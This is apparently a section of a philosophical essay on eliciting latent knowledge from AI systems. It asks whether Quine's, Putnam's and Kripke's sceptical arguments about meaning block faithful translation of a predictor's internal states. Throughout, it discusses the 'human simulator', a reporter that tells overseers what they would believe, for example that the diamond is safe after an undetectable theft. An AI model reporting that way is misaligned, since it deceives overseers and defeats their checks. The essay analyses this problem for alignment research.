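A defender of ELK might conclude that the sceptical arguments are unsound. This requires premise 2 in full, which says that for at least some ordinary questions, there is a fact about what a human speaker means. If that is true, the sceptics' general conclusion that nothing fixes what any speaker means is false. A critic could still claim that nothing fixes what a machine's states mean, since the human case would not refute this narrower conclusion. But the critic could no longer rely on the gavagai, permutation and quus arguments, because they supported the false conclusion about people just as strongly.

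A more cautious defender would say that the arguments may be sound but give no reason to treat machines differently from people. This reply needs only premise 1. Someone convinced by Quine will presumably still ask friends what they meant and believe witnesses. If he does, he can't dismiss questions about a machine's knowledge on Quine's authority alone. But this may not reassure an engineer who is trying to train a direct translator much, because it allows that there may be no correct translation, for machines or for anyone.

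The objection can also be used to set a standard: machine reports need only be as determinate as human testimony. If every acceptable translation manual for a witness gives the same answer to a question, the vault's overseers should want the same to be true of the predictor, but they need not want more. The success of translators supports this standard, though it does not refute Quine, because it shows that people manage with whatever determinacy their words have. The predictor might still fail to meet the standard, since its states might not settle whether the diamond is safe in cases where a witness's words would.

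### Where the fault lies

The objection does not show which of the sceptics' premises is false. This seems to be an advantage, since the defender can reject the arguments without a theory of meaning. But Searle (2010), in *Indeterminacy, Empiricism, and the First Person*, held that if Quine is wrong, we ought to be able to say exactly how and why.

According to Gregory's *Indeterminacy and the Data of Introspection*, Searle took indeterminacy to be a *reductio ad absurdum* of the behaviourist view that meaning involves only stimuli and dispositions to respond to them. He thought the view must be false because it leads to this absurd result. In a passage that Pagin (1995) quotes, Quine accepted that indeterminacy follows from his behaviourism but denied that this refutes behaviourism.

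Suppose Searle was right that something between the stimulus and the response fixes what people mean. If it is the speaker's internal causal organisation, a network has causal organisation too, and its states may be as determinate as a person's. But Searle also listed consciousness among the things that behaviourists leave out. If consciousness fixes what people mean and networks have none, Quine's argument would fail against people for a reason that doesn't apply to networks, and premise 1 would be doubtful. The defender can state the objection without knowing where Quine's argument goes wrong, but it is hard to be fully confident in premise 1 without at least a rough idea.

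The objection also doesn't show that any method of eliciting latent knowledge works. Someone who has refuted Quine, Putnam and Kripke still has to find a way to train the direct translator rather than the human simulator, and to address the impossibility proof by Friedl and colleagues.

### Companions in guilt

Objections of this kind have a long history in ethics. A companions-in-guilt argument defends a suspect practice by showing that a trusted practice has the same alleged defect. The name comes from the philosopher J. L. Mackie, who defended moral error theory, the view that moral judgements are attempts to state facts but there are no moral facts. Cowie and Rowland give a simple example in their *Introduction* to a collection of papers. Suppose someone argues that there are no moral facts because people disagree about morality so widely and persistently. People also disagree about the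 age of the earth. The best estimates are about 4.5 billion years, while young-earth creationists believe it is closer to 6,000, yet neither side concludes that the earth has no particular age.

Cowie and Rowland distinguish two claims that such an argument needs, which correspond to premises 1 and 2. The companionship claim is that the sceptical argument extends to the trusted practice. The costliness claim is that giving up the trusted practice would be so implausible that we should reject the sceptical argument instead. Cowie and Rowland also grant that the strategy can defeat an argument but does not establish the correct view. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Companions in Guilt Arguments in Metaethics* reports that Richard Joyce, who defends the error theory, makes a related complaint that his opponents confuse the theory with one argument for it. A critic of ELK could similarly give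 up Quine's argument and still hold that the predictor's concepts are too alien to translate.

*Companions in Guilt Strategy*, an encyclopedia entry, describes the two usual ways these arguments fail. The cases may differ in a relevant respect, or the companion may turn out to be guilty too. Both objections have been raised in the dispute about Quine. Chomsky argued this way when he compared translation with physics, and Quine answered that the cases differ. *Semantic Indeterminacy and Scientific Underdetermination* (2022) describes the later exchange, in which the critics replied that linguistics studies facts about meaning and the Quineans answered that linguistics is itself suspect to the extent that it appeals to "meanings".

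Lillehammer's *Companions in guilt* uses an imaginary animal to show how cases can differ. Suppose someone believes in "girds", silvery birds that weigh about 500 grams and have gills, and tries to persuade a doubter by pointing out what girds share with familiar things. Some vegetables also weigh 500 grams, but this is irrelevant. Some fish are silvery too, but nobody found the colour puzzling. Fish also share the puzzling feature, gills, but gills are unremarkable in an animal that lives under water and very strange in one that lives in the air.

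Even if meaning is exactly as indeterminate in a predictor's states as in human speech, that indeterminacy might be harmless in conversation and dangerous in a system that engineers train to score well. Whether training makes this difference depends on how training works, which the sceptical arguments don't cover.

Lillehammer still thought such comparisons useful for defence. Each one removes a reason for doubt, and enough of them may leave little room for a damaging difference. The parallels between people and machines in the arguments of Quine, Putnam and Kripke provide this limited defence.

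Cowie once argued that companions-in-guilt arguments in ethics could never work. *Rescuing Companions in Guilt Arguments* (Cosker-Rowland, 2016) sets out Cowie's dilemma, which also applies easily to meaning. If we trust human communication because of a feature that machines lack, the human case gives us no reason to trust communication with machines. If we trust it because of a feature that machines share, such as causal contact with diamonds, the defender could cite that feature directly without mentioning people. The second possibility is less worrying, because the human case gives philosophers a reason to believe that something fixes reference, even while they disagree about what it is.

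Cosker-Rowland imagines a parent who comes home from an island in the South Pacific and questions a very young daughter about it. She knows that 246 people live there, that they got the internet on 3 December 2013 and that their favourite dish is passion fruit yoghurt. Suppose the parent somehow knows that nothing explains her knowledge. The parent could not then reasonably keep doubting that she will get the next question about the island right, but could still reasonably doubt clairvoyants in general. Cosker-Rowland concludes that once we accept some instances of a strange relation, its strangeness is no longer a good reason to reject other instances of it.

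If a network's states represent the world in the same sense as people's thoughts do, anyone who accepts that thoughts have definite content has already accepted what seems strange about a network's states having it. If they represent the world only in some looser sense, the network is more like the clairvoyant. To find out which is true, we would need to know how people come to understand one another, how much of this holds for current AI models, and whether a machine's concepts could be too different from ours for the comparison to hold.

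The objection also fails if translating human speech is itself ill-posed. Cowie and Rowland point out that anyone can run companions-in-guilt arguments in reverse. A critic who accepts premise 1 and is convinced, for Quine's reasons, that translating a machine's states is ill-posed can conclude the same about translating human speech.

Such a critic is hard to argue out of this position. Cowie (2016), in *Good News for Moral Error Theorists*, considers someone who reads on a departure board that a train leaves at 08:25. The board seems to give her a reason to believe this whether or not she wants to, which would make the reason comparable to a moral one. But an error theorist who already denies that torturing the innocent is wrong will readily deny that she has such a reason, and will admit only that the board is evidence about the train. *No Perils of Rejecting the Parity Argument* (2025)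 likewise concludes that the comparison will do little to persuade people who already reject reasons of this kind.

A determined sceptic about meaning can respond in the same way, admitting that friends predict one another and arrange to meet but denying that there is any further fact about what they meant. The defender could reply that meaning is just this sort of successful coordination. That would establish premise 2, since the sceptic has admitted that people coordinate. But the question about machines would then be whether people can coordinate with them in the same way, and people's success in coordinating with one another does not settle that. If the defender insists that meaning is something more, the sceptic can go on denying premise 2, and the dispute turns to what would follow if human communication were indeterminate too.

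## What if human communication is indeterminate too?

Quine would have rejected the premise that translating what people say is unproblematic, because he thought human translation was indeterminate, and not only for remote languages. He wrote in his essay *Ontological Relativity* that "radical translation begins at home" (quoted in Hossein Khani's *Quine and First-Person Authority*). A linguist can use one manual to translate "There's a rabbit" into the local language as "Gavagai", then use a rival manual to translate "Gavagai" back as "There's an undetached rabbit part". The result is a translation from English into English that is perverse but fits everything English speakers are disposed to say.

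### Taking one's own words at face value

Indeterminacy seems to undermine Quine's own position, because if nothing settles what anyone's words refer to, nothing settles what his refer to, including the words in which he stated the thesis. Yet he insisted that his word "rabbit" refers to rabbits. George (2014), in *Quine's Indeterminacy*, makes the problem clearer by imagining Smith, an English speaker disposed to use every word exactly as Quine does. Quine holds that one could correctly take Smith's "rabbit" to refer to something other than rabbits. He admits that Smith could equally interpret Quine's "rabbit" that way, and he claims no private access to his own meanings, so it is hard to see how he can treat his own case as settled.

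George answers that Quine uses "refers" in two ways. When Quine says that Smith's "rabbit" refers to rabbits, he means only that a good translation manual pairs Smith's word with Quine's own word "rabbit". He does not believe in a hidden relation between Smith's word and the animals that the manual might get right or wrong, so if several manuals do equally well, no further fact makes one of them the right one. But Quine doesn't consult a manual for his own word. Anyone who speaks English will agree at once that "rabbit" refers to rabbits, because that is how English speakers use "refers" and quotation marks. Quine can switch to another language and consider strange translations of his old words, but he then takes the words of the new language at face value. He can't doubt every word at once, because he always has to use some language to express the doubt.

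Hossein Khani reads Quine less generously than George does. On his reading, indeterminacy applies to our own language as much as to any other, and people escape it only in practice, by "acquiescing in our mother tongue". They choose the translations that make conversation go smoothly, but this doesn't create a fact about what their words mean. Neither reading gives a defender of ELK a fact about what other people mean. George's reading saves Quine from paradox, but even if it is trivially true that a listener's own "rabbit" refers to rabbits, this doesn't tell her what a witness meant by the word.

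He does give the defender a reason to doubt Quine's thesis. The manuals are supposed to fit the speaker's dispositions to assent and dissent, so Quine has to explain which behaviour counts as assent. Quine cannot appeal to a mental act of agreeing, since he allows only public facts. He once suggested muscle activity, but muscles differ from speaker to speaker. The natural remaining answer is that a gesture counts as assent if a correct manual translates it as "Yes". But Quine had defined a correct manual as one that fits the facts about assent, so the definition is circular.

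Late in his career, Quine fell back on a looser test of a translation manual, which was whether it made conversation fluent and negotiation effective. George objects that Quine never explained what fluency consists in, or why there should always be several manuals that produce it. Without a description of the facts that every manual has to fit, Quine can't formulate his thesis properly. This leaves open whether human communication is indeterminate, but Quine hasn't established that it is.

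### Searle's first-person objection

Searle thought that each of us can refute Quine by considering our own case. He argued that if Quine were right, there would be no difference between his own meaning rabbit and his meaning rabbit stage. He knew there was a difference, so he concluded that Quine was wrong. He also denied that Quine could settle what words mean by appealing to the mother tongue, which he called "the mother of indeterminacy" in a passage that Gregory quotes. If behaviour is all there is to meaning, and behaviour doesn't distinguish rabbits from rabbit stages, then taking English at face value can't distinguish them either.

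Gregory replies with a story about two linguists who work in the same village without knowing about each other. One night they both talk to the same villager at a campfire, each using a different translation manual, and the conversation goes well. When they compare notes afterwards, one thinks it was about the villager's religion and the other thinks it was about particle physics. In Gregory's view, Searle's introspection can't rule this out, because it shows him only his habit of translating each English word as itself. When a friend asks a hunter for two rabbits, for example, the hunter takes "rabbits" to mean rabbits, not rabbit stages. The habit is sensible, since any other way of translating English into English would be very tedious.

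The campfire story is hard to believe as it stands. People who discuss religion go on to pray or keep festivals, and people who discuss particle physics go on to build detectors, so the linguists should soon notice that something is wrong. Gregory's point about habit is better. It explains why Searle would feel certain even if Quine were right, so his certainty is weaker evidence against Quine. But it doesn't show that Searle is wrong. Someone who is surer that they mean rabbits than that Quine's behaviourism is true can still reject the behaviourism, much as Lewis rejected Putnam's conclusion before finding the fault in the argument.

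Even if Searle knows what he means, other people have only his words and behaviour to go on, so they may lack the evidence to find out. This would be an ordinary shortage of evidence about a definite fact, which is all a defender of ELK needs in the human case. It would not help with machines, though, if the fact depended on consciousness.

Hossein Khani thinks Quine can accommodate a speaker's authority about her own meaning without any such fact. He borrows the philosopher P. F. Strawson's observation that people apply certain predicates to others on the evidence of behaviour and to themselves without evidence. "Means rabbit" would be one of these predicates. Anyone who has learned the expression has learned both uses, and her community treats what she says about her own meaning as reliable by default. Given enough evidence against her, the community stops regarding her as a competent speaker.

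Davidson found this kind of account unsatisfying because it did not explain why people trust claims made without evidence more than claims made with it, which he thought strange. Hossein Khani answers that this trust is part of knowing how to use the language. That describes the practice accurately but does not explain why it works, which was Davidson's question. So Quine can keep the authority people ordinarily grant to speakers, but he has not explained why speakers deserve it.

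### Fahrenheit and Celsius

Davidson had been Quine's student, and he agreed that understanding another person always involves interpretation, even between neighbours who share a language. Instead of pairing sentences, his interpreter tries to work out when each of the speaker's sentences would be true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a speaker who regularly holds "Es regnet" to be true when it is raining nearby. The interpreter guesses that

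"Es regnet" is true in the speaker's language if and only if it is raining,

and goes on to test the guess against other sentences.

Interpretation is difficult because the interpreter starts out knowing neither what a speaker's sentences mean nor what the speaker believes, and both affect which sentences the speaker holds true. Davidson's solution was the principle of charity, under which the interpreter assumes that the speaker is rational and has beliefs broadly like her own, and chooses the interpretation that makes the speaker's behaviour most intelligible.

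Some indeterminacy still remains. An interpreter could take "Rome" to refer to an area 100 miles south of Rome, and "is a city in Italy" to apply to areas 100 miles south of Italian cities. Like Putnam's permutations, this leaves every sentence with the same truth value. Davidson compared this to choosing between temperature scales. A room has a definite temperature whether we describe it as 20 degrees Celsius or 68 degrees Fahrenheit. He therefore thought, unlike Quine, that there are facts about meaning, which people can describe in more than one way.

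What makes the two thermometers harmless is a formula that converts one reading into the other:

F = 1.8C + 32.

A person who knows the formula can use either scale without losing information. She goes wrong only if she treats a reading on one scale as a reading on the other.

The comparison also works for a harder case of Davidson's, in which the choice of interpretation changes whether a sentence is true. A speaker calls emeralds "blue". Her interpreter can suppose either that she means green by "blue" and is right about their colour, or that she means blue and is wrong about it. Davidson thought nothing in the world decides between these interpretations.

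Now suppose she says that an emerald the interpreter can't see is blue. If he thinks she means green, he concludes that the emerald is green because he trusts her beliefs. If he thinks she means blue, he still concludes that it is green, because he knows she is always wrong about the colour of emeralds. In both cases he infers the colour from her meaning and her beliefs together. He would be misled only if he mixed the two interpretations, taking "blue" to mean blue while trusting her beliefs about emeralds. There may be no unique answer to what colour she believes the emerald to be, but he can still learn its colour from her.

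Davidson's comparison is less reassuring about Quine's argument from rival theories. Quine eventually counted two theories as rivals only if nobody could reduce one to the other, term by term and sentence by sentence. If translators could attribute either of two such theories to a speaker, no simple formula would convert one translation into the other. It is unclear whether people's everyday beliefs can ever be translated in such different ways, and Quine offered no convincing example. Davidson's view seems more plausible for claims about rabbits and emeralds.

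Critics have objected to Davidson much as Searle objected to Quine. Smith (2006), in *Davidson, Interpretation and First-Person Constraints on Meaning*, describes the complaint that Davidson's account is too third-personal, because it makes thought and language depend too much on an interpreter. If the speaker's own point of view helps to settle what she means, her meaning should be less indeterminate than it appears to an interpreter.

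### Agreement instead of facts

Kripke's sceptic concludes that no fact about a person makes it the case that she means plus rather than quus. Kripke attributed to Wittgenstein what he called a "sceptical solution", which accepts this conclusion and tries to show that people can go on talking about meaning anyway. Kripke did not endorse this solution himself.

The solution replaces the search for a fact with two practical questions about when people may say "She means plus by 'plus'" and what they gain by saying it. A person considered entirely alone gives whatever answer seems right to her, and nothing distinguishes its being right from its seeming right. Other people can compare her answers with the ones they are inclined to give. A teacher who sees that a child gets simple sums right and makes only the kind of mistakes children make will eventually say that the child means addition. If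 the child later answers 5 to 68 + 57, and keeps giving answers like that, the teacher will take it back.

People gain a great deal from this practice. Someone who asks a grocer for five apples expects him to count as she does, and she can plan her shopping because he usually does. According to Kripke, people simply agree in most of their answers, and this agreement entitles them to say that they mean the same thing. The agreement doesn't come from a shared meaning that each person has privately grasped.

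Kripke also denied that the correct answer to a sum is, by definition, whatever most people would say. The community's agreement governs when its members may credit someone with meaning addition, but it doesn't make 68 + 57 equal 125. Similarly, the diamond isn't safe just because everybody agrees that it is.

### Can anyone deny all facts about meaning?

The philosopher Paul Boghossian argued in 1990 that denying all facts about content is self-undermining. He used "the content of a sentence" to mean, roughly, the condition under which the sentence would be true. He considered two ways of denying that anything has content.

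If no sentence has a condition for being true, then sentences of the form "S means that p" don't have one either. So a sceptic about meaning can't say that these sentences are all false, because a sentence can be false only if it has such a condition and the world fails to meet it.

A more careful sceptic would say that sentences about meaning are neither true nor false, because they don't state facts. They might work more like cheering for a team. Boghossian thought that this position depends on a substantial notion of truth. On a thin notion, calling "Snow is white" true is just another way of saying that snow is white, and any meaningful statement can be true in that sense, including one about meaning. So the sceptic needs truth to be a real property, and needs some meaningful statements to be neither true nor false.

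Whether a sentence is true depends on what it means as well as on how the world is. If there is no fact about what "Snow is white" means, there is no fact about whether it is true. The sceptic then has to say that talk of truth doesn't state facts either, which means giving up the notion of truth that the sceptical position relies on.

Searle had a simpler objection of the same kind. He argued that to understand Quine's thesis, we must grasp a difference between "rabbit" and "rabbit stage", but the thesis seems to abolish that difference. Gregory answers that the words behave differently within any one translation manual. If a linguist translates "gavagai" as "rabbit", she has to translate some other local word as "rabbit stage", and a rival linguist might swap the two translations. We can therefore understand the difference relative to a manual without supposing that each word has a fixed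 meaning.

Quine can give a similar answer to Boghossian. He denied that another person's sentences have a meaning beyond what the acceptable translation manuals have in common. He never denied that his own sentences are true or false, since he took English at face value and argued within it. Boghossian's argument works best against a sceptic who tries to deny all content at once from outside any particular language, and Quine, as George reads him, thinks there is no such position to argue from.

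Kripke's sceptic has a more serious problem, because his conclusion covers everyone's words, including the words he uses to state it. Kripke saw this problem, and suggested that Wittgenstein might have disapproved of stating the conclusion so bluntly. One way out is to read the sceptic as arguing only from his opponents' premises. He then shows that those premises commit people who believe in facts about meaning to denying such facts, without himself asserting that there are none.

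This avoids the contradiction, but it also weakens the result. If a set of premises leads to a conclusion that nobody can coherently assert, the obvious response is to look for a false premise. Those who believe in meaning might have been wrong to expect that a fact about meaning must look like a fact about dispositions or mental images. So Boghossian gives a good reason to think that Kripke's argument fails somewhere, though he does not say where.

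### Translation relative to a manual

A determined sceptic will reject all of this, so a defender of ELK can't use human communication to prove the sceptical arguments unsound. The more cautious reply, that these arguments give no reason to treat machines differently from people, still holds. Quine relies on a translation manual to understand his friends and doesn't think it is the only correct one, so he can hardly object if engineers do the same with the predictor.

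This also gives the engineers a target. Suppose they choose a manual m, which assigns the predictor an answer m(q) to each question q. The direct translator relative to m is the reporter that always answers m(q). Other manuals may define other direct translators, but a reporter can still be right or wrong relative to m, just as a thermometer can be right or wrong in Celsius. But if another acceptable manual gave a conflicting answer about the diamond, choosing m would only hide the problem.

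It may seem that a sceptic could defend the human simulator's answers as true by choosing a suitable translation manual. After a perfect theft, the simulator answers "The diamond is in the vault". This is false if the words have their usual meaning, but true if the sentence means that an onlooker would believe the diamond is in the vault.

Davidson's emerald speaker shows why this does not help. If an overseer gives the reporter's words their usual meaning, she has to allow that it is wrong whenever an onlooker would be. If she takes it to be describing an onlooker's opinion, she learns only what an onlooker would think. The choice between these interpretations is harmless, but neither lets her learn from the reporter whether the diamond is there when the theft is good enough to fool an onlooker.

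Two English speakers have an advantage that engineers lack, because they can translate each other's words by the same words unless something goes wrong, and they seldom have to think about translation manuals. The overseers can take their own word "diamond" at face value, but nobody grew up speaking the predictor's internal code, so engineers have to find a manual for it before they can follow one.

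### What would admit a machine?

Kripke's solution makes talk of meaning depend on a community, so a sceptic who adopts it might say that machines do not belong to one. But Kripke held that we may still say that Robinson Crusoe follows rules, even though he is alone on his island, and that when we do, we take him into our community and apply our own tests to him. If this is all that membership requires, people can extend it to a machine by applying the same tests.

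The machine's construction doesn't rule it out either. Quine asked what we would do "when we get to Mars", and George takes this to show that Quine wanted an account of meaning that allowed for communication with creatures whose anatomy differs from ours. Quine doesn't mention nerves or muscles in his late test of fluent conversation, and neither does Kripke in his test, which concerns the answers a speaker gives and how other people respond to them.

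But the test that a machine could pass most easily is also the least useful for ELK. Suppose the community accepts that a reporter means what people mean by "The diamond is in the vault" if its answers agree with theirs on every question they can check. The direct translator passes, but so does the human simulator, which does better than the direct translator whenever the people checking the answers make a mistake. Quine's test has a similar weakness, because conversation goes smoothly with a reporter that always tells people what they would have concluded anyway.

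Admitting the reporter to the community would also not establish what the predictor knows, because the community would be judging only the reporter's use of words. A reporter could use "diamond" as competently as anyone else and still fail to report the predictor's information that the diamond is gone.

People test one another's actions as well as their answers. If the customer expects five apples and the grocer says "five" but hands over three, his correct arithmetic will not reassure her. A comparable test for a machine would check the reporter's answers against what the rest of the system does. If the reporter's answer is that the diamond is safe, but the predictor's video shows a jeweller discovering next week that it is glass, something has gone wrong. This test would catch some human simulators, but not when the theft leaves no trace that a later video would show.

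The community also accepts that people mean addition when they do sums that nobody else has done. It assumes that someone who has agreed with everyone else so far will keep agreeing, and that if she doesn't, others will eventually notice. Overseers make the same assumption when they expect a reporter that has answered the easy questions correctly to get the hard ones right too. Kripke took people's agreement as a basic fact and did not try to explain it. Whether overseers may expect the same of a machine depends on why people who have agreed on familiar cases usually go on to agree on new ones.

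## How do people understand and learn from one another?

Kripke took it as a basic fact that people who agree on familiar cases go on to agree on new ones. Late in his career, Quine tried to explain this fact, partly because his own theory had made it look like an accident. For simple sentences such as "There's a rabbit", he had replaced meaning with "stimulus meaning", roughly the range of sensory receptor firings that would prompt a speaker to assent. But no two people have the same receptors, so the sentence has a different stimulus meaning for each speaker. The theory did not explain why two speakers both say yes when a rabbit runs past. Kemp recounts in *Quine, publicity, and pre-established harmony* (2017) that the problem bothered Quine for about thirty years.

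### Finding the same things alike

Quine's eventual answer came from Darwin. Suppose two sightings of a rabbit affect Ann's nerves in ways that are similar for Ann, and Ben's nerves in ways that are similar for Ben. If the same holds for many other pairs of events, Ann and Ben share standards of similarity, even though nobody has compared Ann's nerves with Ben's. Quine thought natural selection had given people these shared standards because they have similar needs and live in the same surroundings. For example, people notice a rabbit that comes into view and ignore a random patch of sky. He called this a "pre-established harmony", after Leibniz, who believed that God had arranged for separate minds to stay in step.

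A child who has learned "red" from blood, tomatoes and ripe apples will apply it to boiled lobsters without further instruction, because she and her teachers find the same things alike. If she found different things alike, she might apply it to cucumbers, and nobody would have had any warning. Shared standards of similarity make most of the deviant rules that Kripke's sceptic imagines very unlikely in practice. They don't refute him, since he can accept that everyone will go on in the same way and still ask what makes it the right way. Nor do they settle whether a word refers to rabbits or to undetached rabbit parts, since anyone who sees one also sees the other.

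Quine thought people could share a language without being alike internally. He compared speakers of a language to bushes trimmed into identical elephants, with different twigs inside each. Ann might even see every colour as its opposite, but this would make no difference to her conversations with Ben as long as they both called tomatoes red.

A translator can also use the resemblance between people. In late passages collected in *Materials for indeterminacy of translation* (2017), Quine described the translator's method as empathy. She hears the man say "Gavagai" when she, in his place, would have said "Rabbit". She avoids translations that give him absurd beliefs or give his language a grammar too complicated for its speakers to have learned. These constraints rule out many perverse translation manuals, but they can conflict, and Quine saw no fixed rule for how much strange grammar a translator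 should accept to avoid a strange belief. He still expected two careful translators to produce manuals that conflicted somewhere.

### Being right about what is in plain view

When the linguist translates "gavagai" as "rabbit", she relies on Davidson's principle of charity. As the philosopher Ryan Simonelli explains, she credits the speaker with believing that a rabbit is nearby because there is one and he can plainly see it. Without charity, she could just as well translate "gavagai" as "kangaroo" and assume that he is very bad at telling rabbits from kangaroos, and nothing he said could count against that translation.

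Davidson argued that people could not have the beliefs they have unless the world were broadly as they take it to be (Sosa, *Davidson's Epistemology*, 2003). The linguist needs only a much weaker assumption, that the man is usually right about things he can see, hear or touch. She can test it as she goes, because a good translation of his words about rabbits should help her make sense of what he does about them. He may be wrong about the stars, or about why crops fail, without becoming hard to understand.

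### Words that reach further than their speakers

People often talk about things they cannot see, including some they would not recognise if they saw them. Putnam said he could not tell an elm from a beech, but he thought his word "elm" still referred to elms because he shared the word with a community in which some people could tell the two apart. Kripke gave a similar account of names. Someone who knows only that Cicero was a Roman orator can still refer to him, because she learned the name from people who had learned it from others, in a chain that goes back to Cicero.

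In *What Did You Mean by That?*, Rapaport (2002) discusses the psychologist Jerome Bruner's example of a physicist who warns her young child that electricity can give him a shock. The child's idea of electricity may be empty or even wrong, but Bruner thought the two could still talk about the same thing, and that the conversation might improve the child's idea. Rapaport partly disagrees. He holds that each has access to electricity only through a private concept of it, so strictly they share only the word. This seems too strong, since a child who sticks a fork in a socket is shocked by electricity, not by his concept of it.

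If Putnam and Kripke are right, we should not assume that a speaker's word refers to whatever best fits her own beliefs, because those may be mostly mistaken. Her word can get its reference from people who know more, but such people have to exist. If nobody had ever been able to tell elms from beeches, Putnam would have had no expert to defer to.

People have also built a vocabulary that does not depend on the speaker's point of view. Two people facing each other across a table will disagree about whether the salt is on the left, but they will agree that it is on the west side if they know which way is west. Dates, units of measurement and street addresses work in the same way. It is not obvious what it would mean to translate directly from one private point of view into another, especially if the two have different senses. People dealt with this in practice, without a general theory, by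 using an impersonal language that is easy to translate into from almost any point of view. This also requires far fewer translations. A hundred speakers would need 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 translations to connect every pair directly, but only 100 if each speaker translates between her own view and the common language.

A common language lets people find out whether they agree, but they can agree and still be wrong. For example, two hikers with the same faulty map may both say that the village is to the west when it is to the east.

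### Different concepts behind the same word

None of this requires two people to have the same concept of anything, and they often don't. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (2023), Marti, Wu and colleagues tried to count how many versions of an ordinary concept there are. They recruited 1,799 people online and asked half of them about animals and the other half about American politicians. Each person got one of ten targets in their category, such as "finch", and 36 pairs of other animals or politicians, and chose the member of each pair that was more similar to the target. One question was whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. Every pair appeared twice so that the researchers could check whether people were answering at random.

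People gave the same answer the second time in 88% of cases, but two people picked at random agreed only about half the time. The researchers then sorted people into groups with a statistical method that prefers few groups but adds another when it predicts the answers better. They found between 5 and 13 groups for each animal and between 9 and 19 for each politician. They also applied to concepts a technique that ecologists use to estimate how many species they failed to catch, and the estimates for the wider population went up to about 50. The chance that two random people belonged to the same group was between about 14% and 70% depending on the animal, and between 13% and 33% for politicians.

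The participants had little idea of this. They also had to guess how many people out of 100 would agree with each answer, and they guessed about two-thirds across most of the range of true figures. Even people whose answer almost nobody shared tended to think they were in the majority.

In a second experiment, Marti and colleagues asked 1,000 new participants yes-or-no questions about features, such as whether a finch is smart, and found a similar number of groups. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but they disagreed about whether seals are graceful. Marti and colleagues point out that some of this disagreement may be about the word "graceful" rather than about seals.

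The study probably shows more about concepts than about reference. Two people who disagree about whether a penguin is more like a chicken or a whale would presumably still pick out the same birds at the zoo, though the researchers did not test this. There is also evidence that the differences between people's concepts are limited. *How the mind sees the world*, a commentary on work by Hebart and colleagues, reports that people share a representation of objects based on a small number of meaningful dimensions. The two findings may be compatible if people use much the same dimensions but weight them differently. Either way, people with measurably different concepts of a seal still talk about seals without trouble.

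### Misunderstanding and repair

Some philosophers think it ought to be impossible for people to understand and learn from one another. On a holistic theory of meaning, what a word means to someone depends on its place in the whole network of their other words and beliefs. No two people have exactly the same network. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that, if holism is true, no two people ever mean the same thing by what they say. It would also follow that no two people share a belief, that translation is impossible and that nobody can change their mind.

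Rapaport is a holist and accepts that no two people mean quite the same thing, but he denies that this is a disaster. Bertrand Russell even thought such differences were necessary. Someone who has walked down Piccadilly attaches more to the name than someone who has never been to London, and Russell argued that if words had to mean the same to both, the traveller could not tell people at home what she had seen. Rapaport thinks people almost never understand each other perfectly but almost always come close, and that most of the remaining differences are too small to matter. If Cassie believes that some particular object is red and Oscar has no such belief, Oscar will miss a few of the associations in what she tells him but will probably still understand her main point.

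People can reduce larger misunderstandings through what Rapaport calls negotiation. The hearer forms a hypothesis about what the speaker meant and tests it, perhaps by asking "By 'X', did you mean Y?", or by saying something and seeing whether the reply surprises him. He learns from the result by revising his beliefs, then repeats the process. He never has to look inside the speaker's head, and Rapaport doubts that looking would be enough, because the hearer would still have to interpret what he found.

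One of Rapaport's anecdotes shows what happens without this cycle. As a graduate student in Indiana, he heard the Australian philosopher Richard Routley lecture on endangered species. Rapaport and his fellow students thought Routley was describing an imaginary creature called the "blue wile". Although they shared a language, a profession and presumably some knowledge of whales with him, they realised only after the lecture that he had been talking about the blue whale.

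Other misunderstandings might survive any amount of conversation. The mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn once overheard some chemists discussing a molecular structure that they could not work out. He thought they were talking about lattice theory, a branch of mathematics, because everything they said made sense on that interpretation. He told them the solution to the mathematical problem, and they understood it as the solution to their chemical one. Rapaport admits that he can't rule out such "crazy interpretations". He considers them irrelevant unless they make a practical difference, and thinks that when they do, people will notice that they need to negotiate.

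This is a reasonable answer to Fodor and Lepore, but it depends on what people would notice. De Bruijn's mistake was harmless because the two problems had the same structure, so a correct answer to one was a correct answer to the other. His mistake would have caused a problem if the chemists had asked him to pass them the molecule.

### Trying and checking

Acting together can reveal a misunderstanding that talk alone would not. Wittgenstein imagined a builder who calls out "slab!" or "brick!" and an assistant who fetches the stones. If the assistant thinks "slab" means brick, the builder finds out when he asks for a slab and gets a brick. Goldreich, Juba and Sudan (2011), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication*, formalised this idea and asked when two parties who start with no common language can still get something done.

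Their model has a user with a goal and a server that might help. A typical user is a computer that has to print a picture on an unfamiliar printer without knowing which format the printer accepts. An imaginary referee watches what happens and decides whether the user has achieved the goal, so "success" has a fixed meaning even though the messages do not yet have one. A server counts as helpful if at least one possible user could achieve the goal with it. Sensing is the user's ability to tell, at least roughly, how the referee would judge its progress.

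Goldreich and colleagues proved that if the user can sense progress with any server, it can achieve the goal with every helpful server, without knowing in advance which one it has. In their proof, the user works through a list of all possible strategies, U₁, U₂, U₃ and so on. It follows U₁ until it senses that things are going wrong, then switches to U₂, and continues down the list. Because the server is helpful, some strategy Uₖ on the list would work. The search stops at Uₖ or before if the earlier attempts have done no lasting damage and the user does not reject a strategy that is working.

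They also proved that if a task ends and the user has to recognise when it has finished, no strategy can work with every helpful server unless the user can sense success. Tasks that go on forever do not always require sensing.

The same framework defines a good translation. Let f be a function that turns messages in the user's language into messages in the server's, and let f⁻¹ turn the server's replies back. If U is the user's strategy, U_f follows U but passes every outgoing message through f and every incoming one through f⁻¹. Then f is a good translator for that user and server if U_f achieves the goal. George had complained that Quine never explained what makes conversation fluent or negotiation effective. The referee supplies that explanation, at least for one goal at a time. But the definition allows more than one f to pass, so Quine could accept all of this.

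The theorem gives a defender of human communication limited support. It shows that two parties can begin cooperating without a shared language, or even similar minds, but the method could be hopelessly slow. If the right strategy is the billionth on the list, the user may have to fail almost a billion times, and Goldreich and colleagues say they do not recommend building such a system. *Semantic Communication for Simple Goals Is Equivalent to On-Line Learning* later showed that, in one version of the theory, efficient users depend on all the servers having been designed to be efficient under a common "belief". People seem to have something similar. A linguist doesn't try every possible meaning of "gavagai", because she and the man already find the same things worth mentioning, so "rabbit" is near the top of her list.

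The server also has to be willing to help. *Universal Semantic Communication II* (2009), an earlier paper by Juba and Sudan, states that the goals must be verifiable and compatible. The customer's goal is verifiable because she can count her apples, and it is compatible with the grocer's because he wants her to come back. If she asked him whether the apples came from a particular farm, she could not check his answer by counting and would have to decide whether to believe him.

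### From understanding to believing

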